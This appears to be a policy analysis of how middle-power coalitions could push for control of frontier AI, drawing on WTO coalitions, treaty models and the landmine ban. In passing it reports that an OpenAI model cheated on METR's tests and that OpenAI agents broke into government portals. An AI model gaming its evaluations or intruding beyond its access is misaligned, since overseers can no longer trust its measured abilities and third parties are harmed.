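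Five of the six states that left the G20 trade coalition eventually signed trade agreements with the United States, but Ecuador's talks broke down in 2006. Ecuador, Guatemala and Peru later rejoined the coalition.

The group survived the six departures because Brazil, China and India had enough weight to block a farm deal under consensus rules without those members. Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala also belonged to the Cairns Group, an older alliance of farm exporters that includes Australia and Canada, so they could leave the G20 and still press for farm reform.

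### Which causes the two cases can separate

Doha and Cancún differ in several respects at once, which makes it hard to isolate the reason for the different outcomes.

| Possible cause of cohesion | Like Minded Group, 2001 | G20, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | Many demands, each important to different members | One subject, with the main internal conflict settled in advance |
| Large members that bear costs | India, with little support at the end | Brazil, China and India |
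| Payments between members | None reported | Concessions in the common text |
| Shared research | Extensive | Extensive |
| Agreed fallback position | None reported | None reported |
| Dependence on the outsiders' markets | High for many members | High for some, and most dangerous where access was still uncertain |
| Pressure to reach a deal | Very strong | Weaker, with no final bargain on farming |

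Both groups made strict demands and offered little in return, so that strategy can't be enough on its own to break a coalition. Both also had good research, which wasn't enough to hold the Like Minded Group together, though Panagariya suggests that some of India's research was poor. One of India's main demands was faster growth in textile quotas, even though it was not filling most of the quotas it already had.

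The character of the states is also a weak explanation, because Pakistan accepted the compromise at Doha in return for concessions but stood firm at Cancún two years later.

The shared agenda, the strength of the largest members and the weaker outside pressure all favoured the G20, but we cannot tell from these two cases alone which mattered most. The medicines campaign succeeded at Doha under the same outside pressure that broke the Like Minded Group, which is limited evidence that a focused agenda and some flexibility matter. The six departures isolate the effect of what each state needed from Washington, because the 20 states differed in those needs but had the same agenda, leaders and research.

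Neither case tests a fallback position, meaning a lesser result that members agree in advance to accept together. Officials told Narlikar and Tussie that developing countries already struggle to find the staff and time to agree on one common position. Without a fallback, though, a coalition must either hold to its full demand or let each member decide for itself how much to give up.

A focused agenda is not enough on its own to sustain a trade coalition. In their survey of earlier trade coalitions, Narlikar and Tussie find that most groups built around one issue were short-lived and had little influence. The Cairns Group did better in the late 1980s, but it had American support. Coalitions that agreed on everything could be too inflexible. In the same period, ten developing countries refused to discuss trade in services and would not even consult others about their draft. A more flexible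 group led by Colombia and Switzerland wrote the text that became the basis for the next round.

Narlikar thinks weak states keep making all-or-nothing demands because the gap in power is so large, though she considers the approach ineffective (cited in Steiner 2021, *Developing State Coalition-Building*).

*Developing Country Coalitions at the WTO* (2007) argues that the WTO's legal structure helps developing countries sustain coalitions in some cases and hinders them in others. The departures of 2003 show how it can hinder them. WTO members must normally offer a tariff cut to all other members, so they can't use it to reward just one. But the rules make an exception for free-trade agreements, and Washington could offer El Salvador or Peru such an agreement as a reward.

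### When only the leaders are in the room

Large members can hold a coalition together or break it. The NAMA 11 was a group of developing countries formed in 2005 to resist deep cuts in their industrial tariffs. In 2006 it rejected a formula that would have reduced a 30 per cent tariff to 10 per cent. *Developing Country Coalitions in the WTO Doha Round* (Ismail, 2011) describes how the group consulted its members at each stage and defended special exemptions for Argentina, South Africa and Venezuela. Ismail led South Africa's delegation, which coordinated the group, so he had an interest in presenting it well.

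His account of its failure is more persuasive for that reason. In July 2008 the WTO's director-general, Pascal Lamy, moved the decisive talks into a meeting of seven participants: the United States, the EU, Japan, Australia, China, India and Brazil. South Africa was not invited. Brazil was willing to accept the resulting compromise, India had reservations, and Argentina, South Africa and Venezuela kept pressing for better terms. The other members had no chance to agree on a joint response. The talks then collapsed over a different issue, protection against surges in farm imports.

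Separating the leaders from the members they were supposed to represent was enough to produce this split, so nobody had to bribe or threaten Brazil.

Ismail also summarises Narlikar's later work on why states form coalitions. One cynical theory is that governments join to be bought off, since only a member can win concessions for leaving. Narlikar thinks this cannot be the main reason, because partners who all expected betrayal would not cooperate and the opponent would not take them seriously. She recommends an agenda that covers every member's concerns, a broad membership, and concessions from large members to small ones, such as better access to their markets. The G20 might have been harder to split if Brazil and India had offered similar concessions to Central American exporters, though neither could have matched the American market.

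### The signatories of the September 2026 call

Twelve of the 20 countries that signed the call for control of frontier AI are American treaty allies: Australia, Canada and ten European members of NATO, counting Türkiye. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are Gulf monarchies with close military ties to the United States. Kenya and South Africa are the only African signatories. The other four are Ireland, Kazakhstan, Moldova and Singapore.

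Their agenda is narrower than the Like Minded Group's but still contains two demands. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". These aims can support each other, because the scientific expertise that the signatories want for every region would also help countries check models. But they can also conflict, because a compulsory test might delay a model that a signatory wants to use, and a dominant power could offer that signatory early access if it dropped the test.

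The signatories have not said publicly which part each cares about most, so their priorities have to be inferred from what they do elsewhere:

- **European members and the Commission** seem to want outside testing and warnings about incidents. The EU already has binding AI rules, and an international standard would spread some of the cost of enforcing them. Its cybersecurity agency also needs continued access to American models.
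- **Canada and Australia** appear to want safeguards without losing American technology or trade. Canada's trade agreement with the United States and Mexico was due for a joint review in 2026.
- **The United Arab Emirates** wants to become a major site for AI computing, which requires American chips. Signing also gives it a voice in the rules. Bahrain's aims are harder to read.
- **Kenya and South Africa** have the most obvious interest in the promise of expertise and wider access. Kenya also opened talks on a trade agreement with the United States in 2020, which puts it in a position similar to Colombia's in 2003.

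South Africa may be harder to threaten than Kenya because it has less left to lose. In 2025 the United States imposed a 30 per cent tariff on South African goods and said it would exclude the country from the 2026 G20 summit.

The experience of 2003 suggests that signatories are most likely to leave when they are waiting for something the United States can still refuse. Most signatories in AI are in that position. Mexico could stay in the G20 because a treaty protected its exports, but no comparable treaty guarantees access to frontier models or advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, needs new export licences for chips as it builds data centres.

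The group's leading members are also weaker than the G20's were. Emerson identifies 13 likely core members of a middle-power coalition: the EU, its five largest member states, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Britain. Only six of them signed the call: the EU (through the Commission), Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada and Norway. Brazil, China and India, which led the G20, did not sign. The Commission and Germany could give the group market power, but nobody yet knows whether they would accept American penalties to protect a demand that matters more to Kenya than to them.

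A coalition could give its smaller members a reason to stay. Funding evaluators in Nairobi or sharing computing power for tests would deliver part of what the coalition's call promises without needing US or Chinese permission. Kenya would then lose something by leaving, even if its departure made no difference to the treaty. Formal commitments could give it more to lose.

Shared research is further along. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU were founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The United States and Britain were founding members too, so the coalition can use the network to develop common testing methods but not as a private source of advice. American companies also hold much of the necessary evidence.

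The signatories have no public fallback position. An obvious one would be to share incident reports among themselves if they cannot get an international institution. If they agreed on this in advance, a wavering government could accept the fallback instead of making its own deal, but opponents would also learn how little the group might settle for.

The choice of forum could divide the signatories sooner than any threat. Canada, Germany and the EU have seats in both the G7 and the G20, where Norway's prime minister would like to raise the subject. Norway, Finland, Kenya and most of the other signatories have a permanent seat in neither. Negotiating there would leave the two governments that launched the call outside the negotiating group, roughly as South Africa was at the WTO in July 2008.

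## What a coalition can achieve without the dominant power

The treaty banning landmines has been in force since 1999 without the United States, Russia or China. A coalition that can do useful work without the dominant powers is harder to break, because its members lose something by leaving even if those powers refuse to take part. How much a group can do alone depends largely on who benefits from its work. If outsiders benefit too, a state can stay out and leave the work to others, even if nobody has bribed or threatened it.

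### Barrett's model of self-enforcing agreements

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) presents the best-known economic model of this problem. It concerns treaties that no third party can enforce, which last only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

In a worked example published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), ten identical countries share a pollution problem. Each unit of pollution that any of them cuts is worth 10 to every country, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/8. If *Q* is the total cut by all ten, each country's net benefit is 10*Q* − *q*²/8.

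A country acting alone cuts 40 units, because any further unit would cost it more than the 10 it gains. Treaty members also count the benefit to one another, so three members cut 120 units each, the point at which the next unit costs 30, and ten members cut 400 each. Countries outside the treaty still cut 40 each.

| Members | Cut by each member | Net benefit to a member | Net benefit to an outsider | Total for all ten |
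|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Suppose one of four members leaves. It goes back to cutting 40 units, which saves it 3,000. The other three now cut 120 each instead of 160, so the world's total cuts fall by 240 units, and the leaver loses 2,400. It gains 600 overall, so a group of four is not stable. A country leaving a group of three saves 1,600 and loses 1,600, so it has no reason to leave, and the treaty settles at three members. Those three achieve only 12 per cent of what full cooperation would add.

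In this version, the stable group has three members no matter how much the countries stand to gain. In other versions, where each further cut is worth less than the last, the stable group can be any size, from no countries to all of them. But with many countries, a large group is stable only when the treaty adds very little to what they would have done anyway. Members can punish a deserter only by cutting less themselves, and in a large group one departure gives them little reason to do so. Barrett also modelled countries that meet repeatedly and can renegotiate their punishments, and found similar results.

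If the model is right, a long list of signatories may not mean that an agreement changed what governments do. About 150 countries signed the climate and biodiversity conventions after the 1992 Rio summit, and the FAO paper raises the possibility that those treaties only recorded what governments already intended to do. The same may be true of the September 2026 call on frontier AI.

The most obvious criticism of the model is that it treats countries as identical. If they differ, those that suffer more from pollution have more reason to join. This makes it easier to see who would form the group, but the model then no longer predicts a single outcome. The economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco found in 1993 that payments between countries could enlarge a stable group, provided some members first committed to staying.

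Besides cutting back their own efforts, members can restrict trade with outsiders. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with non-members, and every UN member state has joined it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, considers trade restrictions for climate treaties but warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. He prefers separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

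For AI, the most important assumption is that every state benefits from cooperation, whether or not it joins. This is roughly true of a test that makes a model safer worldwide, but not of a confidential incident report, which members can share among themselves and withhold from everyone else. States can't free-ride on that kind of cooperation, because those that stay out get none of the benefit.

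### The landmine treaty

A ban on landmines also benefits the states that join, because a mine mostly endangers people near it. Governments first tried to address anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on or approaches them, through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The consensus rule that now holds up talks on autonomous weapons also held up the talks on mines, and in May 1996 the parties agreed only to restrict the mines' use.

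In October 1996, Canada hosted about 50 governments that favoured a ban on anti-personnel landmines. At the end of the meeting, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. He had not cleared the invitation with Canada's allies.

Canada, Norway, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland were among the core group that led the process. Austria wrote the first drafts, and the group worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network of private organisations. To take full part in the final negotiation in Oslo, a government had to endorse a declaration in favour of a complete ban, and 97 did so in Brussels in June 1997. If the Oslo conference could not reach consensus, it could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority.

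The United States had preferred the UN's Conference on Disarmament, which includes Russia and China but works by consensus. It joined the Canadian process only in August 1997 and brought five requests to Oslo:

1. an exception for mines in Korea
2. a narrower definition of "anti-personnel mine", so that it could keep those it packed together with anti-tank mines
3. a later start, either through a more demanding condition for entry into force or through a nine-year delay for some duties
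4. stronger verification
5. a right to withdraw when a state's supreme interests were at stake, including in wartime

The verification request was compatible with a ban, but the other requests would have let the United States sign while keeping some of its mines for years. An exception for Korea would also have been hard to confine to Korea, because any government with a dangerous border could have asked for one too.

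Few delegations supported the package. In the final days President Bill Clinton discussed the terms by telephone with other leaders, including Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, and the conference gave the Americans another 24 hours to find support. The United States withdrew its proposals on 17 September. The conference adopted the treaty the next day without the exceptions, and 122 states, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, signed it in Ottawa that December.

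The core group thus gave up the signature of the most powerful state, the United States, to keep its treaty text. It could do so because the treaty needed only 40 ratifications, from any states, to take effect, and each member could destroy its own mines without American help. Governments also had a strong domestic reason to keep the text intact. Diana, Princess of Wales, had campaigned against landmines and died the day before the Oslo conference opened.

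The United States is not known to have threatened any country's trade or aid over the treaty. The refusal at Oslo is therefore good evidence that allies can turn down an American request, but weak evidence that they would have withstood penalties like those in the shipping dispute.

#### Effects on states outside

The Mine Ban Treaty changed what some non-members did. More than 50 countries had once produced anti-personnel mines, and by the early 2020s only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped. Members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, which removed a large source of supply.

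The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for a while it followed much of it. In 2014 it promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside Korea. President Trump dropped that limit in 2020 and President Biden restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 Biden agreed to send such mines to Ukraine, which was a member of the treaty. The treaty doesn't fully explain the earlier American restraint, because Congress had banned exports in 1992 and American forces had last used the mines on a large scale in 1991, both before the treaty existed. Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine. Outside pressure seems to work best on a government that cares about its reputation and has little use for the weapon.

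#### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania announced in March 2025 that they intended to leave the treaty, and Finland followed in April. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Their governments cited the increased military threat from Russia, which borders all five, and no outside power had offered them a reward for leaving.

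Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state that is at war when its six months' notice runs out must remain in the treaty until the war ends. The United States had objected to this kind of restriction at Oslo. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, which the text does not provide for.

About 160 members remained, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The departures were serious because the states that left were among the most likely to need mines, and a promise not to use a weapon matters most when it comes from a government tempted to use it. The treaty had held for a quarter of a century while giving up mines seemed to require little sacrifice.

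Finland left the landmine treaty in January 2026 and helped launch the call for control of frontier AI that September. A government can support restraint in general and still abandon a particular limit when it feels threatened. A country under attack could likewise abandon compulsory AI tests if they kept it from using a cyber-defence tool. An emergency exception could make that less likely, though a government might use it too readily.

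### Which AI safety terms need the United States or China

A government can destroy its own landmines, but it can't inspect a training run in California without American cooperation. AI safety terms differ in how much of that cooperation they require.

| Safety term | What a coalition can do alone | What it lacks without the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Incident sharing | Pool reports from members' agencies, companies and users | Failures inside American and Chinese laboratories, unless the developers disclose them |
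| Joint evaluation | Test released models and agree on common methods | Guaranteed access to unreleased models and their internals |
| Conditions on market access | Refuse to let companies sell untested models to members' citizens | Control over models that companies use internally or sell elsewhere |
| Checks on large training runs | Inspect data centres in members' territory | Access to most of the world's large data centres |
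| A slowdown or halt | Bind members' own developers | The developers at the frontier |

Sharing incident reports is the easiest measure to begin. A member state whose hospital or ministry is attacked by an AI agent already has the evidence, and other members can use its report to protect themselves. The coalition would miss accidents that developers kept quiet about. But even ten governments comparing attacks on their own systems might recognise a pattern that none could see alone.

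Joint evaluation can begin with any model that the public can use or download. Work on unreleased models depends on permission that others can withdraw. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that the American directive of June 2026 came ten days after Anthropic had opened Mythos 5 to European bodies. Even with access, evaluators face technical limits. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in the same month that an OpenAI model had cheated so much on its tests that METR could not measure its abilities reliably.

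A coalition can also set conditions on sales in its own markets without foreign permission. But because these conditions apply at the point of sale, they would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

A coalition cannot check training runs effectively without the dominant power. An inspector would want to know how many chips a data centre contains, who is using them and how much computation a run has used. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for October 2025 in units of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000, China 231,000, and the other six G7 members together 79,000. Inspecting every chip in those six countries would cover far too little of the world's capacity to show whether anyone was training a dangerous model.

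Members could still practise inspections on their own machines. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 processors, would be large enough for a serious trial. A tested procedure might make verification easier to accept later, since a government could see what inspectors would look at and which secrets they would leave alone.

A slowdown needs the American and Chinese governments from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would postpone AI that far surpasses humans, possibly for decades. It treats both countries' participation as key and gives each a place on its executive council. A report described in Axios' *First look* (2026) similarly proposes that the two countries agree on a "verified slowdown", which would spread the last stage of development over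 perhaps a decade instead of one year. The September signatories did not ask for anything like this, so they can pursue much of their agenda without the two powers.

### Conditions on market access

A group of states can tell developers to accept outside tests or stay out of its market. Franklin (2026), in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends mandatory rules for every model that operates in middle powers' territory, including incident reporting and cross-border legal liability. He hopes companies would comply to keep their customers, regardless of the US and Chinese governments' views.

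A coalition's leverage over a developer depends on its size. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year in each of ten states, and complying with their common test costs it $3 billion a year in delay and staff. It would leave one or two states rather than comply, but it would comply if four required the test, because leaving them would lose it $4 billion a year. The group of ten could therefore lose six members and still secure compliance. If each state instead required its own $3 billion test, the developer would have no reason to comply with any of them.

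In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht doubts that governments could enforce such rules once they became burdensome. A frontier developer would ask the US administration for help, and European governments know they risk retaliation. He thinks such rules worked when officials could introduce them quietly, as with European data protection law, but that AI now attracts too much political attention for that.

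His argument fits the American threats over digital taxes and regulations. It has not yet been properly tested for frontier AI, because the European Commission received its enforcement powers only in August 2026. Developers can also hurt a market by refusing to sell there, and European agencies were uncomfortable without Mythos in the spring of 2026. A company has less reason to refuse a test it already performs for someone else, so a coalition would do better to start with tests close to what the leading developers promised in the Paris Call.

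Franklin also sees an opportunity with China, which has set up its own AI safety association and may trust middle powers more as they drift away from Washington. If China accepted the middle powers' rules, American companies could not claim that safety measures put them at a disadvantage against Chinese rivals. He admits his argument relies on "a heavy dose of hope".

### Control of chip-making equipment

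The American industry depends on European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers, which gives their governments another source of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and its optics come from Zeiss in Germany. These governments could make export licences depend on verification. A chip factory would get new machines only if it recorded where its AI chips went, and buyers would have to accept inspections.

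This applies earlier in the supply chain than a market condition, so it could affect models that developers never sell. It would work slowly, because existing machines would keep making chips and existing data centres would keep training models. It would change little in China, since the Netherlands has never licensed ASML to export these machines there. It would mostly affect factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States that make chips for American companies.

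Leicht accepts that the suppliers have leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". They would immediately lose sales and risk penalties from the United States, which also protects them militarily. It could disrupt production of the equipment too, because ASML's light sources come from its plant in San Diego. Nearly all of the few suppliers would have to take part, so a single refusal could defeat the effort. Of the main supplier countries, Germany and the Netherlands signed the September call, while Japan and South Korea did not.

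### The Oxford blueprint

In a plan drafted at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers pool computing power, researchers and specialised data to build frontier models together. Training a model costs about the same whether it serves one country or twenty, so a group can share a cost that no member could afford alone. The partnership would also guarantee its members access to the models, which would weaken any threat to cut them off from models built elsewhere.

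The blueprint forecasts the cost of the most expensive training run and of the computing cluster behind it:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

Europe has committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure, including five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 specialised chips each, planned for 2027. According to the blueprint, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to the partnership, because it includes people such as a Canadian who has worked at a San Francisco laboratory for 15 years and may not want to move.

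The plan's members would start far behind and have to catch up with competitors who are still accelerating. An article from Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers against developing frontier models for this reason. It suggests investing instead in factories, robots and semiconductors, which would give them bargaining power because advanced AI needs physical industry. Hatz, who helped to write the blueprint, and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth of America's AI computing power, and they expect a substantial gap until at least 2030. Distributed training can now join data centres in different countries, but nobody has demonstrated its newer techniques at the scale of the largest models. The partnership would still have to buy most of its chips from American suppliers, under American export rules.

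Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey say that joint ownership "does not make a partnership safety-leaning by default", though it would let governments choose to spend more time on safety during training. A partnership struggling to catch up would face some of the same pressure to hurry as the companies. The strongest argument that it would help a coalition is that members would have an asset to share. They could get part of that benefit sooner from a model just good enough to keep hospitals and ministries running.

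### The Conjecture and ControlAI agreement

In 2025, researchers linked to Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed a much more confrontational treaty. They want middle powers to act without waiting for a superpower to agree, and to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans.

The treaty would start once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Members would accept verification themselves, stop exporting AI-related hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. If a non-member continued dangerous research, all members would together impose a fixed series of penalties, from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. As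 the group grew, staying out would do a country more harm, until each superpower might prefer joining to facing the other's bloc alone.

The starting condition is meant to spare countries from going first, since none has to antagonise Washington until the group is large. The 20 countries that signed the September call would not meet it. In 2024 they produced roughly 15 per cent of world output and had about 6 per cent of the world's people. Adding the rest of the EU would satisfy the economic condition but leave the group's share of world population below 10 per cent, so the treaty would need India or several other very populous countries.

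Leicht says the plan is honest about what stopping the superpowers would take, but sees "great rewards for defection" and no way to back down. The first state to defect could keep its trade with the United States and perhaps get early access to a model. The proposers expect the group to share the losses from retaliation, but the United States could retaliate against members individually. When a critic raised this in an online discussion, one of the proposers conceded that the first version had not dealt with bilateral pressure and suggested very heavy penalties for defectors, which the remaining members would have to impose when their own position was weakest.

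The proposers rely more on governments' convictions. They argue that a government would not abandon the coalition for a tariff cut if it believed superintelligence would end its country's independence or kill its citizens. But in Dal Bó's model, a group does not become more expensive to split when its members place an enormous value on success. The proposers also acknowledge that a superpower that thinks it is close to superintelligence may accept any temporary economic loss to get there, so the plan is least effective when the need for it is greatest.

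### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit in September 2026 without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*). The White House then said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

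The dialogue covers some of the same subjects as the September signatories. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Bessent says he expects the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". They would also warn each other promptly of serious incidents. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of that warning channel were still unsettled on 19 November, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

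The Shenzhen meeting produced an understanding on military AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry's account was vaguer, mentioning keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

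Barrett's model gives one reason to take a deal between two states seriously, because in it only small agreements hold, and when only two countries share a problem, both join. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so a group of two could cover more of the danger than a group of 20 other states. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay that was a runner-up in a prize contest, adds that frontier AI is developed by perhaps two dozen organisations, whose chief executives the two governments can summon by name. It also argues that a warning channel needs only one official with authority on each side.

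Such a deal could bypass the coalition. If Washington and Beijing agreed on their own testing practices, other states could only accept or reject the result, and a hesitant signatory could say that the two powers were already handling the matter. Washington appears to want limited talks of this kind. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology and would not allow it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

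A direct line between Washington and Beijing also leaves out other countries that might be harmed. Veja reports that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal as well as American sites. Under the arrangement as announced, Chinese officials might hear about the next such failure before Australian officials do.

But the dialogue also weakens an American argument against the coalition, because the United States will find it harder to reject pre-release testing as a foreign scheme after agreeing to discuss it with China. The September signatories could ask for a modest commitment, such as a promise to warn any country whose systems are at risk, and offer their own test methods and incident reports in return. China has called for wider international cooperation on AI and would find such a request awkward to refuse. The United States could accept it without creating a new institution.

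Verification looks less promising. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. To enforce that rule, officials need to know who is using a foreign data centre. Inspectors checking training runs under a treaty would want the same information, but Beijing is unlikely to see it as neutral while Washington uses it to hold back Chinese companies.

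The dialogue depends heavily on two leaders whose other disputes are unresolved. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and they were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If relations worsen, the two governments may stop using the incident channel when it is most useful. Other states would then need their own way to warn one another, and they can set one up without waiting for the outcome of the talks.

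## Arrangements that make leaving harder

A coalition is harder to split if its members lose something by leaving, or lose less when an outside power punishes them for staying. States have tried to arrange this in several ways, including treaty clauses and shared oil stocks. The European Union's members have a common trade policy and a binding law on AI, so if they yield to outside pressure, a looser group probably would too.

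### Entry-into-force clauses

Under an entry-into-force clause, a treaty binds no state until enough have joined, so no government takes on duties while others wait. The starting condition in the Conjecture and ControlAI plan is one example.

The more states that must join for a treaty to take effect, the more easily an outsider can block it. In Dal Bó's model, if a treaty among 20 states requires all 20 to join, the outsider has to cover only two states' loss from breaking ranks. If 12 are enough, it has to cover ten states' loss, five times as much.

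Requiring particular states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect is riskier still. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not done so or have withdrawn their ratification, so the treaty is still not in force after 30 years.

The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases could take effect only once 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with 36 per cent, rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, which had 17 per cent. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after agreeing terms with the EU for joining the World Trade Organization, and many observers thought the two were linked.

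A treaty on AI testing might count market size in the same way, since developers comply to keep customers. Germany could then become as pivotal as Russia was. The clause also stops protecting the group once the treaty takes effect, and it did not keep Poland or Finland in the landmine treaty.

### Ratification and domestic law

Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a "two-level game" in a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. A negotiator bargains both with foreign governments and with parliament, parties and industry at home. Putnam calls the deals that could win approval at home the negotiator's "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

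A government can benefit in negotiations from having a small win-set, meaning that its legislature would approve few possible agreements. A minister who can show that parliament would reject any exemption from AI testing has a good reason to refuse one, and the other side gains little by pressing the minister personally. Legislatures did block some of the agreements that the United States sought over the International Criminal Court.

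But a law delays a retreat more reliably than it prevents one. If the two sides' win-sets (the deals each can get approved at home) don't overlap, the talks fail and the outside state may impose the penalty anyway. The outside state can also put pressure on domestic politics. If it threatens a country's carmakers, they may lobby parliament to change the law, which would enlarge that country's win-set.

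### Compensation for punished members

A fund that compensates punished members reduces the damage each member expects from staying in the coalition. Suppose ten states have each paid 10 into a fund. It pays up to 25 to any member that an outside power punishes for keeping the common position. A member that leaves loses its claim on the fund.

Each state values the position at 10 and would suffer 40 in damage if punished. It sees a 50 per cent chance that the power will carry out its threat and punish every threatened member that stayed. Without the fund, a threatened member that stays has an expected loss of 20, which is more than the position is worth to it, so it does better to give way. With the fund, the choice depends on how many members share the money.

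| Members threatened | Payment to each if all stay | Damage not covered | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 7.5 | Hold |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 10 | No difference |
| 6 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 | Give way |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 15 | Give way |

The fund becomes too small once a sixth member is threatened. If that member left, the other five could share the 100, which is just enough to make staying no worse than leaving. The departures could stop there if the coalition can still achieve its aim without it. If the members had only promised to contribute later, each departure would also reduce the fund.

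With the fund, the power must also threaten six states instead of one. Carrying out that larger threat would cost more, so the members may find it less believable. If they put the chance of punishment at 30 per cent and all ten are threatened, the expected loss is 9 and they all hold out. Without the fund, the expected loss would be 12 and they would all give way.

The fund can run out while a penalty is still in force. If the penalty does 40 in damage a year to each punished member, four of them would empty the fund in the first year and receive nothing from it in the second.

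Lithuania received some help of this kind after China blocked its exports. Taiwan announced a $200 million investment fund for the region and a $1 billion credit programme in January 2022, and the European Commission allowed Lithuania to lend €130 million to affected companies. Neither was a common fund, since Taiwan had its own interest in the dispute and the loans were Lithuania's money. Later that year, de Pulford, who runs an international alliance of legislators concerned about China, proposed a multilateral compensation scheme.

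The EU is planning a fund, the "Solidarity Mechanism", for members facing coercion or retaliation. Commission President von der Leyen announced it in October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Soaring energy costs push EU to release oil reserves, delay regulations*. Its size was undecided in July and would depend partly on how hard China retaliated, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares economic protection measures in case of trade war with China*. El Balad, an Egyptian site relaying Bloomberg, reported that several governments wanted to cut spending in the EU's next long-term budget. Such cuts could leave the fund small when members most need it.

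Somebody also has to decide which losses qualify for compensation. If Chinese customs officers hold up a shipment and deny any political motive, the exporter may struggle to prove a claim. Some losses, such as a visa or access to a frontier model, can't be replaced with money.

### Shared supplies

States can also prepare substitutes for what an outsider might withhold. After Arab producers cut off oil to the United States, the Netherlands and other countries in 1973, importing countries founded the International Energy Agency. Members that import oil must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, and members can release their stocks together. In October 2026 the EU agreed to release 100 million barrels of oil and diesel over four months through the agency. The EU was responding to high prices caused by war in the Middle East, not to a threat against one member, but the same stocks could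 be used in either case.

Europe has no comparable reserve of chips. El Balad reports that in 2026 European carmakers persuaded the Commission to temporarily suspend sanctions on a large Chinese chip supplier, after warning that their chips would run out within weeks. Von der Leyen has since proposed a European Corporation of Critical Raw Materials to buy and stockpile materials for chips, batteries and defence, according to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026).

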